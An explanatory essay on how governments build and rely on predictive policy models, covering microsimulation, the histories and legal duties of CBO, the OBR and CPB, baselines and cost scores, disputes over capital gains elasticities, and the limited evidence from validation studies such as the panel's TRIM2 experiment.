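# How governments have relied on predictive policy models, and what this suggests for AI advisers

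## What are official policy models, and who relies on them?

A policy model is a computer model that predicts the effects of a proposed law or programme, such as its cost, how many people it will reach, and which households will gain or lose. Governments have used such models since the late 1960s, and several countries now require a public body by law to publish estimates of these effects.

The usual type of model for taxes and benefits is microsimulation, which applies the rules of a reform to each record in a sample of people or firms and adds up the results. Mathias André gives a French example in *Microsimulation*. When France created a wage top-up for low earners in 2016, legislators settled the aims and the budget, and analysts ran many scenarios through a model named Ines until they found a bonus size that met the aims within the budget. The model's output therefore set one of the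 law's main numbers. Models of the whole economy instead use equations to link national totals such as investment, prices and employment, and they cannot show how a change in one programme affects one group of people.

### Forecasts, baselines and scores

Official bodies publish two kinds of numbers, which newspapers often confuse. A forecast of the whole budget adds up all the revenue and spending a government can expect over several years, under some set of assumptions about the economy. An estimate of one reform isolates the difference that reform makes.

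Britain's Budget of October 2026 is an example of the first sort. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the country's official forecasts, cut the government's "headroom", the margin by which the government is expected to meet its own borrowing rules, by more than £8 billion, to £15 billion. The OBR attributed the fall to conflict in the Middle East, according to Investment Week's *Budget 26* (2026). Readers can't tell from the headroom figure whether the OBR accurately estimated how much any particular tax change would raise or cost.

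The two sorts of number are connected by the baseline, the projection of what would happen without the reform. A proposal's score, which officials more formally call a cost estimate, is the official prediction of its effect on the public budget, measured against that baseline. For example, if food aid would cost $100 billion next year under existing rules and $103 billion under a new bill (invented figures), the baseline is $100 billion and the score is $3 billion.

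The choice of baseline affects the politics of a score. In 2001 both the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for the US Congress, and the White House budget office projected surpluses of about $5.6 trillion over ten years. Philip Joyce (2024) recounts in *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50* that, against this baseline, President George W. Bush's tax cut appeared to reduce a surplus rather than increase a deficit. Joyce is a scholar of public budgeting who once worked at CBO and wrote a book about it.

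In *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*, CBO warns that its baseline projections "are not predictions". They describe how the budget would evolve if Congress left current laws broadly in place, but Congress regularly changes those laws. Such projections are conditional forecasts, meaning predictions that hold only if stated assumptions about law and the economy hold. For its October 2026 forecast, for example, the OBR used energy and financial prices from the ten working days to 19 August, more than two months before the Chancellor's speech (*Economic and fiscal outlook*, 2026). If oil prices had jumped in September, the forecast could have been wrong even if the model had no flaws.

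### From welfare models to budget offices

The American economist Guy Orcutt proposed simulating individuals in the 1950s because he wanted something more realistic than the whole-economy models he had worked on. Early in the 1960s researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, built a tax model with encouragement from the Treasury. The method's first big use was in welfare policy. In the late 1960s a commission under President Johnson wanted to know whether the country's aid programmes needed reform, and national totals could not show which families received several benefits at once. The commission's staff therefore built a model, Reforms in Income Maintenance (RIM), that worked family by family. Officials soon used it to simulate President Nixon's Family Assistance Plan and rival plans in Congress. The National Research Council's *History* (1991) records that one job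 required RIM to simulate thirteen reforms in a single pass through the data.

Successors followed quickly. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, released the Transfer Income Model (TRIM) in 1973, and some of its analysts left to build a rival, MATH, at the firm Mathematica. Between 1974 and 1976 the Department of Agriculture used MATH to test more than 200 variations of food stamp reform, work that ended in the Food Stamp Reform Act of 1977. In 1977 the Carter administration also wanted a welfare plan that combined cash with public jobs. Staff at the health and welfare department found TRIM too hard to adapt and wrote a new model in five weeks, while the Labor Department paid for additions to MATH. Each department used its own estimates as the two negotiated a plan for the president. Congress rejected the plan, and by 1980 the health and welfare department's new model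 was no longer used. This account comes from the National Research Council's *Microsimulation Models* (1991), an expert panel's review of the field for the government agencies that paid for the models.

Until the mid-1970s only the executive branch could produce such studies. Congress also objected that Nixon would sign spending bills and then refuse to spend the money, and that the president's budget was the only plan for the whole budget. The Congressional Budget Act, which Nixon signed in July 1974, created CBO as a second source of numbers.

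The House wanted the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to estimate what bills would cost. Robert Reischauer, a later director, compared this to dropping a bill down a manhole and getting back a slip of paper with the cost twenty minutes later. The Senate wanted broader policy analysis, and its candidate, the economist Alice Rivlin, became the first director in February 1975. CBO soon began using microsimulation, with Mathematica running the model, and Congress came to use CBO's estimates as the standard for judging proposals.

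The Treasury made Britain's official forecasts until 2010, when the Chancellor, George Osborne, set up the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2022) gives "past weaknesses in the credibility" of forecasting as the reason for the change. Osborne gave a parliamentary committee a veto over the appointment of the OBR's leaders because he wanted "absolutely no doubt that this is an independent body".

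The Dutch body is by far the oldest of the three. The cabinet founded the CPB Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis in September 1945 under the economist Jan Tinbergen, and a 1947 law gave it its legal basis. Every spring, the bureau still publishes the Central Economic Plan named in that law. The document describes the state of the economy and, as CPB notes, has never been a plan.

### What the law asks of each body

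In the United States, section 402 of the Budget Act requires CBO, "to the extent practicable", to estimate the cost over the first five years of each bill that a House or Senate committee reports, except bills from the Appropriations Committees. CBO must also compare its estimate with any made by the committee or a federal agency. In practice, its estimates cover five or ten years. It issues 600 to 800 a year, plus about 400 for mostly uncontroversial bills that the House considers under a fast procedure.

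The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, a committee of both chambers of Congress, produces the estimates for tax bills, and CBO passes them on. The Treasury works for the president. Its Office of Tax Analysis brought a version of the Brookings tax model in-house in the 1970s. Officials relied heavily on both the Treasury's and the Joint Committee's models in the debate before the Tax Reform Act of 1986.

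CBO gives priority to committees and helps individual members when its staff have time. Committee staff send draft bills to CBO, and analysts reply in confidence with preliminary estimates. Some of the most influential estimates are therefore never made public. Joyce reports that committees often rewrite a bill at this stage, after learning that it would cost more than they meant to spend or thought they could defend.

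The formal estimate should come early enough for the committee to print it in its report on the bill, but it does not always come before the vote. Joyce (2021), in *The Role of the Congressional Budget Office in a Modern Congress*, cited a recent count of 291 estimates for bills that reached the House or Senate floor. CBO had finished three quarters of them before the chamber took up the bill. The rest may have been late partly because CBO was slow and partly because leaders would not wait.

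CBO makes no policy recommendations. Joyce traces this practice to Rivlin's March 1975 meeting to organise the agency, and every director since, whether nominally Democrat or Republican, has followed it. The practice also limits what legislators can learn from a cost estimate. A health measure that lengthens lives may raise federal spending, because people receive publicly funded care for longer, and the estimate will include that spending but not the benefit of longer lives. Joyce thinks that Congress should weigh both, but that CBO would come close to recommending policies if it tried to put a dollar value on benefits.

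The UK's *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* sets out the OBR's duties. The OBR must publish at least two forecasts each financial year and, once a year, assess whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal rules. Before 2025-26, it made that assessment with every forecast. It has a right to the government information it needs, and the Treasury may not dictate its methods.

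The Chancellor commissions each OBR forecast with at least ten weeks' notice. For the October 2026 Budget, the OBR gave an incoming Chancellor a first assessment on 20 July and completed its economic forecast, excluding any new policies, on 8 September. The forecast it published included the Budget measures. Departments usually make the first estimate of what a measure will cost, and the OBR scrutinises and certifies the figure, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). CBO, by contrast, usually makes the first estimate itself.

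Since October 2024, the Act has also required the Treasury to ask the OBR for a forecast that takes account of any measure above a certain size before a minister announces it to the House of Commons. If the Treasury does not ask, the OBR must alert a parliamentary committee and produce a costing of its own. Temporary responses to an emergency are exempt.

The Act also forbids the OBR to consider what any alternative policy would do, so an opposition party cannot have it cost a rival programme. By contrast, the Dutch CPB has calculated the effects of election manifestos since 1986 for the parties that ask, and published them side by side so that voters can compare, according to *What we do*. After an election it does the same for the plans that emerge from coalition talks. CPB sits inside the economics ministry, but the rules in *How we operate* bar ministers from giving instructions on its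 methods or the content of its reports. Parliament's requests go through the minister, who must pass on the finished report unabridged.

Many rich countries have an independent budget body, and many of these bodies, like CBO, publish a forecast to compare with the government's own. Only the OBR, CPB and Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau produce their government's official forecast, according to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026).

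### Following an estimate by rule or by belief

Reliance by rule means following an estimate because a procedure requires it, whether or not one believes it. The clearest example is the Netherlands, where a 2013 law requires the government to base its budgetary policy on CPB's projections, so even a finance minister who thinks they are too pessimistic must use them. US law is looser. CBO's estimates are advisory, and the Budget Committees may use them to enforce spending limits but don't have to. Joyce argues that CBO still has to publish a single figure, though everyone knows it will be somewhat wrong, because no one could hold a bill to a limit if its cost lay "somewhere between X and Y". The British rule of 2024 is weaker in another way, since it requires ministers to obtain an estimate but lets them go ahead whatever it shows.

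Reliance by belief means following an estimate because one thinks it is right. A likely example dates from the late 1980s, when members of Congress proposed to let people own a more valuable car and still receive food stamps. A microsimulation model estimated that the change would be expensive, and the National Research Council's panel reports that this estimate deterred Congress from acting. The panel mentions no rule that stopped the proposal, so members seem to have believed the estimate. They may have had other reasons to follow it, though, because Congress had written deficit targets into law in 1985, and a politician can fear news coverage of a high cost estimate without believing it.

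Whether officials relied on an estimate sensibly is a separate question from whether it was accurate. Accuracy can, at least in principle, be checked against records of what happened. Judging the officials' reliance requires looking at what they knew when they decided and how much room they left for error. The surplus projections of 2001 were wrong because neither CBO nor the White House foresaw the end of the dot-com boom. Congress may still have been right to consult them, but wrong to commit so much of a surplus that was only projected. Heavy use is not evidence of accuracy either. By 1991 American officials had been using microsimulation for some twenty years, yet the panel found very little evidence of how its estimates compared with what happened.

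## How does a model turn a proposed reform into a number?

To produce a score, a microsimulation model calculates each household's taxes or benefits twice, once under the current rules (the baseline run) and once under the proposed ones, and compares the totals. The arithmetic for any one household is simple. It is harder to decide which households to include, how many of them will claim what they are eligible for, and how the reform will change what they do, and analysts have to use judgment at each of these steps.

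In an invented example, a government pays each household a benefit equal to a maximum amount, G, minus half of the household's earnings, but never less than zero. The government wants to raise G from $6,000 to $8,000 a year. The country has four groups of one million households each, with annual household earnings of zero, $8,000, $14,000 and $30,000.

### From a survey to a total

Analysts begin with a sample of real households, usually from a government survey. American welfare models have mostly used the Current Population Survey, whose March round asks people about their income in the previous year. Each record carries a weight, the number of households it stands for. Four records with weights of one million would be enough for the invented country, but a real sample has tens of thousands.

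The survey records yearly income, while welfare offices pay by the month, and it misses some people altogether. Analysts who ran TRIM2, the successor to the Transfer Income Model, therefore had to spread income over the months and decide whether to correct for the missing people. Small changes in the data can change the results a lot. For years the main American models put take-up, the share of eligible people who actually claim, above 90 per cent for Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then the main cash benefit for poor families. After 1980 the simulated figure dropped to about 80 per cent. The National Research Council's *Validation* (1991) traces most of the drop to a change in how the Census Bureau coded family relationships. The new coding added about a million eligible families who were less likely to claim, which showed that the earlier estimates had been too high.

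The survey also describes a past year, while the reform will start in a future one. Analysts therefore "age" the data, which makes the score depend on a forecast. They usually raise incomes in line with an economic forecast and change the weights so that the sample matches the expected population. Some models, often those for pensions, instead move each person forward a year at a time, with set chances of marrying, losing a job or dying.

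Next, programmers write the rules as code. With G at $6,000, a household with no earnings gets $6,000 and one earning $8,000 gets $2,000. The other two groups get nothing, because half of their earnings is more than $6,000. With G at $8,000, the four payments are $8,000, $4,000, $1,000 and nothing. If every eligible household claims, the cost rises from $8.0 billion to $13.0 billion, and the score is the difference, $5.0 billion.

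Suppose the analysts had aged earnings by a further 5 per cent. A household on $8,000 would now earn $8,400 and get $200 less under both sets of rules, so its part of the score would not change. A household on $14,000 gets a payment only under the new rules, and that payment would fall from $1,000 to $650. The score would drop to $4.65 billion. The National Research Council's panel says an estimate of the difference between two programmes is usually safer than an estimate of one programme's whole cost, because an error that affects both runs alike tends to cancel. The error does not cancel for people whom the reform covers for the first time, such as the household on $14,000.

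Bills often leave room for interpretation. CBO (2025) gives the example of a 2019 bill that ordered a study of the physical condition of all public schools. The Department of Education could have visited schools extensively or inspected a sample. After consulting experts, CBO assumed a sample, which gave a lower estimate than extensive visits would have. On another 2019 bill, about medical care in tribal jails, the Indian Health Service thought the text could oblige it to provide much more care, but CBO read it as a clarification with no significant cost.

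Not everyone claims a benefit, either. If 80 per cent of households with no earnings claim, along with 60 per cent of those earning $8,000 and 40 per cent of those earning $14,000, the score falls to $3.2 billion. Analysts sometimes have little evidence for such percentages. One bill would have given members of the armed forces more time to decide whether to pay into an education benefit. CBO concluded from limited information that joining was worth more than the money saved by staying out, and it assumed that 75 per cent would join.

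Errors in take-up assumptions can also be hard to see. In the debate that led to the Family Support Act of 1988, Congress considered making every state pay welfare to families with an unemployed parent. The TRIM2 model predicted take-up partly from each state's generosity, which it measured by whether the state already ran such a programme. So when analysts simulated the programme in all 50 states, the model also predicted higher take-up among other kinds of welfare families in the states that had not had it. This was implausible, because a state that is forced to run a programme has not become more generous. Analysts at CBO, whose own model showed no such rise, spotted the problem.

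A behavioural response is a change in what people do because of the reform. In the example, a larger payment lets households on $8,000 work a little less. Households on $14,000 have an extra reason to work less, because they now lose 50 cents of benefit for each extra dollar they earn. If claimants in these two groups cut their earnings by 10 and 5 per cent respectively, their payments rise to $4,400 and $1,350, and the score rises to $3.58 billion. The larger payment may also persuade more people to claim. If take-up in the group that used to earn $8,000 goes from 60 to 70 per cent, and the new claimants cut their earnings too, the score is $4.02 billion.

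| Assumptions | Cost under old rules ($bn) | Cost under new rules ($bn) | Score ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every eligible household claims | 8.0 | 13.0 | 5.0 |
| Take-up of 80, 60 and 40 per cent | 6.0 | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| Claimants on $8,000 and $14,000 also earn less | 6.0 | 9.58 | 3.58 |
| Take-up in the $8,000 group also rises to 70 per cent | 6.0 | 10.02 | 4.02 |

A full-size model does the same sum over all its records: score = Σ w(p₁B₁ − p₀B₀), where w is the record's weight, p is the chance that the household claims and B is the payment. The subscript 0 marks the current rules and 1 the proposed ones.

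Analysts also compare the baseline run with official records and adjust the model until the two agree, a step they call calibration. In the example, payments total $8.0 billion to two million households if everyone claims. Suppose the records show $6.0 billion going to 1.4 million. If the weights are right, only one pair of take-up rates fits both totals: 80 per cent for households with no earnings and 60 per cent for those on $8,000. But analysts cannot get a rate for households on $14,000 from the records, because none of them could claim before, so the 40 per cent used for them is a guess. At 80 per cent, the score would have been $3.6 billion instead of $3.2 billion.

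The analysts could also have explained the gap by assuming that everyone eligible claims and that the survey overcounts poor households. Cutting the weights of the two poorest groups to 800,000 and 600,000 fits the records just as well, but the score becomes $3.8 billion. A model can therefore match today's totals exactly and still be wrong about the reform.

The baseline takes judgment too, because it describes future years. American law requires the Department of Agriculture to review every five years the cost of the basket of food that sets the maximum food stamp payment. The review for 2022, together with inflation, raised that cost by about 23 per cent, and CBO expects the reviews of 2027 and 2032 to raise it again. A 2024 bill would have limited increases to inflation. The savings would have depended on how large the increases would otherwise have been.

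### CBO's health insurance model

CBO does this on a much larger scale for health insurance. Its model estimates which kind of insurance people under 65 will have and what the premiums will be. *How CBO Is Updating Its Health Insurance Simulation Model* (Banthin and Minicozzi, 2018) explains that the agency uses the model both for its baseline and for proposals to change the law. For its spring 2019 baseline, CBO introduced HISIM2, a version with new data and a completely new treatment of how consumers and employers behave. *Sources and Preparation of Data Used in HISIM2* (Banthin, Hendel and colleagues, 2019) describes how the agency adjusted and added to its individual-level data to form the sample.

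The decision-maker in HISIM2 is a "health insurance unit", either a single person or the people whom one family plan could cover. According to CBO's *HISIM2* (2019), each unit chooses a type of coverage for each member, and members can have different types. The choice follows a random utility model, in which analysts assign each option a value to the unit, add a random element for everything they can't observe, and calculate the probability that each option has the highest total value.

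The simplest version of such a model turns the value of each option into a positive number, and the chance that a family chooses an option is that option's number divided by the total. Suppose the number is 5 for an employer's plan, 3 for a plan the family buys itself and 2 for going without insurance. Out of 100 such families, 50 take the employer's plan, 30 buy their own and 20 have none. If the government subsidises the plans that families buy themselves, raising their number in the model from 3 to 5.5, the split becomes 40, 44 and 16. The government then subsidises 44 families, but only 4 of them are newly insured, because 30 already bought their own plan and 10 left an employer's plan. This version assumes that the subsidised plans draw families from the other two options in proportion to how many had chosen each, and a modeller can change that assumption.

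Employers respond too, so HISIM2 models whether they offer insurance. It can't produce a budget score on its own. If a worker swaps an employer's plan for a subsidised one, the government pays the subsidy but may collect more income tax if the employer replaces tax-free premiums with taxable wages. CBO therefore runs HISIM2 alongside its models of taxes, Medicaid (the public programme for people with low incomes) and Medicare (the one mainly for people over 65).

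Some of the largest judgments concern how state governments will respond. In 2012 the Supreme Court made the Affordable Care Act's expansion of Medicaid optional for states. CBO had assumed that every state would expand. It now looked at how states had used earlier options and estimated what share of the affected people lived in states that would expand fully, partly or not at all, without predicting each state's choice. CBO has published segments of HISIM2's code, which lets outsiders see how some of the calculations work, but the code doesn't help them judge a guess like this one.

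### Static, conventional and dynamic scores

In *Broken Budgeting*, Natasha Sarin, a Yale law professor and former Treasury official, uses a rise in the corporate tax rate to distinguish three kinds of effect. A static score counts only the extra money that the higher rate would raise from the same profits. Some companies will respond by reorganising as businesses whose owners pay the tax instead, at a lower rate. A conventional score includes such responses but assumes that the reform doesn't change the size of the economy. Companies may also invest less, making the economy smaller than it would have been. Dynamic scoring also counts this effect and its impact on the budget.

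In the benefit example, the static score is $3.2 billion if analysts hold take-up at its old rates, and counting behavioural responses raises it to $4.02 billion. The definitions leave a grey area, because claimants in that last run earn $0.84 billion less in total, which is both a behavioural response and a very small reduction in the size of the economy. If they would have paid 20 per cent of that money in tax, a dynamic score would add about $0.17 billion for the lost revenue.

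Dynamic scores need many more assumptions than conventional ones, and analysts can leave out effects that matter. In 2022 the senior Republican on the House tax committee asked the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) what it would cost to make a temporary increase in the child tax credit permanent. JCT's conventional estimate was $1.25 trillion over ten years. Its analysts then added $113 billion to the cost for the effect on the economy, mainly because their models predicted that parents with more money would work less. They said they had left out any long-run benefit from lower child poverty. Sarin objects that opponents of the credit still quoted the result as proof of economic harm. She also cites a study of the one-year increase in 2021 that found no significant fall in employment. The study is weak evidence against JCT's prediction, since parents may not change how much they work in response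 to a single year's payments.

Congress decides much of this through its budget rules, which set the period a score covers, now normally ten years, and how far scorers should count wider economic effects. Sarin argues that these rules favour tax cuts, because scorers now estimate growth effects for major tax bills but mostly not for spending bills. Spending on young children also appears only as a cost, because the children will not be earning within ten years. Her complaint about capital gains tax concerns a single number inside the calculation, not the rules Congress sets.

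### One parameter and a tax on capital gains

A capital gain is the increase in an asset's value since the owner bought it. The United States taxes the gain only when the owner sells, or "realises" it, and if the owner dies first, nobody pays income tax on it. Owners can therefore respond to a higher tax rate by holding on to their assets. Economists measure this response with an elasticity, the percentage change in realised gains divided by the percentage change in the tax rate. With an elasticity of 0.7 (economists often drop the minus sign), raising the tax rate by a tenth cuts realised gains by about 7 per cent.

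Both JCT and the Treasury use a curve in which realised gains are G₀·exp(−bt), where t is the tax rate, G₀ is the gains people would realise with no tax and b is how strongly they respond to the rate. The elasticity at any rate is b times t, so it grows as the rate rises. Revenue is t·G₀·exp(−bt), which rises with the tax rate until t = 1/b and then falls. An elasticity of 0.7 at a 22 per cent tax rate gives a b of about 3.2 and a revenue peak near 31 per cent. An elasticity of 0.5 at the same rate gives a b of about 2.3 and a peak near 44 per cent. Between 31 and 44 per cent, a further increase therefore loses money under the higher elasticity and raises it under the lower one.

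*Rethinking How We Score Capital Gains Tax Reform* (Sarin, Summers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of raising the tax rate from 20 to 40 per cent on gains of $1.25 trillion a year. It applies an elasticity of 0.7 in a straight line, so doubling the rate cuts gains by 70 per cent and revenue falls from $250 billion to $150 billion. The paper calls this calculation crude, and it overstates the fall in gains. On the curve above, gains fall by about 47 per cent and revenue rises slightly, to about $265 billion. With an elasticity of 0.5, revenue would reach about $317 billion.

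The official elasticities go back to a dispute in 1990 over President George H. W. Bush's proposal to cut the capital gains tax. Published estimates then ranged from 0.3 to almost 4. JCT used 0.76. The Treasury, which worked for the president, used 0.98, at which a small cut loses almost no revenue. According to *Capital Gains Tax Options* (2026), written for members of Congress by the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury described its number as conservative but never gave a specific method for it. JCT now uses 0.68 and the Treasury 0.72. The Service calculates that raising the rate from 20 to 25 per cent would have brought in an extra $69 billion in 2025 if nobody changed their behaviour. With JCT's current elasticity the extra revenue is about $20 billion, and with the Treasury's it is about $17 billion.

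JCT had estimated that increasing the top rate to 25 per cent would raise $123.4 billion over ten years. Sarin ran a similar proposal through the model of the Budget Lab, a research group at Yale that she helps to lead, and changed only the elasticity. Her estimates ranged from a gain of $557.5 billion, assuming no response from taxpayers, to a loss of $1.1 billion, at an elasticity of 0.9. At JCT's elasticity of 0.68, she got a gain of $124.2 billion, almost exactly the official score, which suggests that the elasticity explains most of the gap between JCT and its critics.

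The critics mainly argue that researchers have mistaken delayed tax revenue for lost revenue. Sarin and colleagues imagine an investor with $100 that grows by 10 per cent a year. At a 20 per cent tax she sells every year and pays $4.16 over two years. At 40 per cent she waits, sells once at the end of the second year and pays $8.40. Someone who studied only the first year would conclude that the higher rate had wiped out the revenue. Real investors clearly do time their sales. Realised gains jumped from $171 billion in 1985 to $324 billion in 1986, just before a tax increase that Congress had already passed, and fell to $144 billion the next year. The critics also point out that more than half of recent gains reached taxpayers through partnerships, funds and similar businesses, where the individual mostly doesn't decide when to sell.

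The Congressional Research Service's *Boundaries on the Long-Run Realization Response to Changes in Capital Gains Taxes* (2025) challenges the official figure in another way, by starting from the fact that in the long run people can't realise more gains than they have. From 1987 to 2023 Americans realised about 61 per cent of their taxable gains, while paying an average of 23.6 per cent in federal and state tax. Even if abolishing the tax made them realise all of their gains, b could be no more than about 2.1, which is an elasticity of 0.45 at a 22 per cent rate. Allowing for the costs of trading lowers the ceiling to 0.34. If people would realise only 80 per cent of their gains without the tax, the ceiling is 0.19. These ceilings depend on an uncertain estimate of how many gains people hide from the tax authorities. With no evasion, the 0.34 would be 0.46, still well below JCT's figure.

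Some of the evidence on the other side comes from tax returns. In *The Sensitivity of the Tax Elasticity of Capital Gains*, Dowd and McClelland (2024) re-examined an influential 2015 study they had written with a colleague, which had estimated the elasticity at 0.72. Correcting a coding error raised the estimate to 0.78. The original study had looked only one year back for the effects of a tax change. When they looked back two, three and four years, they got 0.49, 0.41 and 0.59, and they suggest that about 0.6 may be the better figure. At 0.6, revenue would peak at a tax rate near 37 per cent.

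Dowd and McClelland also question the research that the critics rely on most. Ole Agersnap and Owen Zidar, one of Sarin's co-authors, compared American states that changed their tax rates and found an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5 over ten years. Part of the response in such data comes from rich people moving to another state, which costs the state money but not the federal government, so Agersnap and Zidar subtracted it. Dowd and McClelland suspect that they subtracted too much. Assuming that nobody moves straight away, Dowd and McClelland recalculate the estimates as 0.67 to 0.84.

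The newer evidence suggests that the elasticity is probably below 0.68, so official scores of a modest tax increase are probably too low, though by how much is much less certain. Britain's Treasury is now reviewing the elasticities for its own capital gains tax and asked for more results from the state data. Agersnap and Zidar replied with *Capital Gains Elasticities from Large Tax Changes with Controls for Other Taxes* (2026), which reports ten-year elasticities from 0.10 to 0.53, depending on which tax changes they include and which other taxes they control for. The margin of error around the 0.10 estimate includes both zero and 0.53.

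## How can a policy forecast be checked against what happened?

The argument over capital gains taxes has lasted more than thirty years partly because nobody can look up how much money a rate change raised. A revenue score estimates the difference between what people pay at the new rate and what they would have paid at the old one, and tax records contain only the first amount.

### Why a single estimate is hard to grade

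In March 2013 a member of Congress asked the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) whether it reviewed its past estimates. Its director, Elmendorf (2013), replied in *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections* that analysts did so routinely, but that the effect of a particular law was "often difficult or impossible to determine, even in retrospect". Most of the bills that CBO scores never become law, so they have no outcome to compare, and Congress amends others after CBO has scored them. A law that passes in the form CBO scored usually changes an existing programme, and its cost is recorded as part of that programme's total spending. Medicaid, for instance, cost the federal government $668 billion in fiscal 2025, $66 billion more than projected (Congressional Budget Office 2026), and if a new law had added $2 billion, nobody could have identified it in that total.

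The economy rarely matches a forecast's assumptions, and the law that passes may differ from the one modelled, so a fair test would rerun the model with the actual economy and the law as enacted. The National Research Council's panel warned in 1991 that this could take considerable effort. Reviewers also need to make the comparison after the reform is fully in force but before its wider effects on the economy show up.

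Forecasts for a few laws are easier to check. Medicare Part D, the prescription drug benefit Congress created in 2003, was a new programme with its own payments and premiums, so Elmendorf could compare actual spending directly with the estimate. Spending was about 35 per cent lower. But such cases are probably not typical. Analysts have no past spending or take-up to work from when a programme is new, so their estimates are likely to be less reliable than most.

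One missed forecast doesn't prove much. *CBO Explains Common Sources of Uncertainty in Cost Estimates* describes a cost estimate as generally the middle of the likely outcomes, so even analysts who did their work perfectly would be too high about half the time and too low the other half. To tell bad luck from bad modelling, a reviewer needs many estimates, preferably each with a published range, to count how often the outcome fell inside the range.

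### Testing the model instead of the score

Analysts can avoid some of these problems by testing the model itself. The basic method is external validation, which compares a model's output with records of what happened. Analysts have rarely simulated the exact reform that passed, so they usually have to run a new simulation for the comparison. In ex post forecasting, they apply a more recent year's rules to survey data from several years ago and compare the results with that more recent year's records. In backcasting, they apply an earlier year's rules to current data. Success in either test is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of the future, because someone who already knows the answer can keep adjusting the model until its output matches.

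Sensitivity analysis needs no records of what happened. Analysts replace one part of the model, such as its method of ageing the data, with an equally defensible alternative and see how far the results move. They can do this while legislators are still debating a bill, whereas external validation has to wait for the outcome. But sensitivity analysis can't show which version is right or reveal a mistake that all the versions share. External validation measures the error of the whole model without showing which part caused it, so the panel wanted analysts to use both methods.

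Analysts can also measure how much a model's result depends on which households the survey reached. In a technique called the bootstrap, they draw new samples at random from the survey records and run the model on each one. The panel thought this sampling variation might well be the least important source of error.

In practice, most analysts before 1991 used easier checks, comparing their results with their own expectations, a rough calculation or another agency's model. By comparing models, CBO caught the implausible rise in take-up that TRIM2 predicted in the debate over the Family Support Act. This check fails when everybody shares a false belief, as analysts did for years about take-up of the main cash benefit.

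Reviewers also have to decide which errors matter. A model can predict the total cost correctly but get the mix of families wrong, and a change to the model that improves one result may worsen another. The panel suggested that analysts and officials agree on a "loss function", a formula that gives each type of error a weight. For example, a finance ministry that fears overspending could give an underestimate of cost twice the weight of an overestimate.

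The panel's preference for differences between policies over whole costs holds even when an error only partly cancels. In the invented benefit example, with incomplete take-up, the old rules cost $6.0 billion and the new ones $9.2 billion. If the survey missed a tenth of all households, the model would underestimate the cost of the new programme by $0.92 billion, but the score, which is the difference between the two costs, by only $0.32 billion.

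### Thirteen studies in twenty years

The panel found only 13 earlier validation studies of microsimulation models, although analysts had used the method for more than 20 years and had built at least six major models and 10 to 20 minor ones. Nine of the studies compared a model with outside records, and only one of those clearly did so more than once.

The results were mixed. Kormendi and Meguire (1988) used TRIM2 to simulate how welfare changed between 1979 and 1985, a period that included large cuts. The model's errors were mostly 5 to 30 per cent for the number of recipients and 1 to 6 per cent for the benefits they received. The smaller errors for benefits surprised the panel, because analysts routinely adjust TRIM2 to match the official number of recipients but not total benefits. Doyle and Trippe (1989) found that MATH, the rival model, reproduced the cost and caseload of food stamps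 in 1984 well, but simulated too many households with elderly members and too many with earnings. They also found that ageing the data made the characteristics that analysts had adjusted directly more accurate, but left others no better or slightly worse.

Haveman and Lacker (1984) compared two pension models when there were no outcomes to check them against. For the year 2000, one model projected an average private pension of $3,509 for men aged 65, and the other projected $6,160. Haveman and Lacker had no budget to swap parts between the models, and they concluded that both were so complex that they were in effect "black boxes".

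### The TRIM2 experiment

The panel then ran its own test with the Urban Institute, which maintained TRIM2. They gave the model survey data for 1983 and used it to simulate Aid to Families with Dependent Children in 1987 under that year's rules. They compared the results with the official records states kept to check the accuracy of payments.

They ran 16 versions of the model, which differed in three choices:

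- whether to correct for people whom the survey misses (two options);
- how to spread yearly earnings over the months, with TRIM2's current method or an older one that allowed at most one spell of work and one without (two options);
- how to age the data: not at all, by updating the population's age, sex and race, by also updating unemployment, or by updating incomes as well (four options).

The panel had no strong reason beforehand to think any option was substantially worse than the others. It also supplied the true 1987 population and unemployment figures, so the results leave out any error from forecasting the economy. The spread would probably have been wider in a real debate.

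| Change from 1983 to 1987 | Lowest version | Highest version | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseload | −213,000 | +293,000 | +98,000 |
| Total benefits ($bn) | +1.58 | +3.74 | +2.50 |
| Cases in which no adult had earnings (percentage points) | −0.91 | +1.67 | −2.26 |
| Cases with a Black, non-Hispanic family head (percentage points) | −1.85 | +0.01 | −2.84 |
| Cases with a youngest child under five (percentage points) | −2.76 | −0.64 | −0.09 |

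Some versions predicted that the caseload would rise, and others that it would fall. In the last three rows, the actual change was outside the range predicted by the 16 versions.

The errors in benefits look smaller as shares of the whole programme. Benefits in 1987 came to about $16.2 billion, so the lowest estimate was about 6 per cent too low and the highest about 8 per cent too high. But an official who wanted to know how fast the cost had grown would have got 11 per cent from one version and 27 per cent from another, when it had actually grown by 18 per cent.

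A score compares two policies in the same year, so it differs from growth over four years. The panel wanted to simulate a large reform, such as a national minimum benefit, to see whether the versions agreed better on its effect than on the totals, but it lacked the time and money. The experiment therefore did not test the panel's advice that differences are safer than levels, which rests on reasoning.

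No version was clearly best. The version in everyday use came relatively close to the records on family size and the size of benefits, and did relatively badly on families' income and the sex of the family head. The correction for missing people and the method of ageing changed most of the results substantially. The treatment of monthly earnings had much less effect.

The panel also compared TRIM2 with a simple benchmark that assumed nothing had changed since 1983. The benchmark did far worse than TRIM2 on the make-up of the caseload, but it beat many of the TRIM2 versions on the number of participants and some other totals. It missed the size of the caseload by 98,000, while the versions with the lowest and highest estimates missed by 311,000 and 195,000. On total benefits, however, it missed the full $2.5 billion change, an error about twice that of the worst version.

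The benchmark had favourable conditions, since the welfare rules changed little between 1983 and 1987. It would presumably have done worse after a major reform, which is when officials most need a model. The period was also unusual because unemployment fell from 8 to 5 per cent. The test covered only one model over one period, so it can't establish how large TRIM2's errors usually were.

The experiment exposed an unexpected fault in the 1987 data. Simulations of 1987 that started from 1983 data sometimes did better than those that started from 1987 data. Analysts investigated and found that the newer survey contained too few eligible families in eight states, which was unusually many. In Michigan, the number of simulated eligible families had dropped by 22 per cent in a year, and the analysts couldn't fully explain why.

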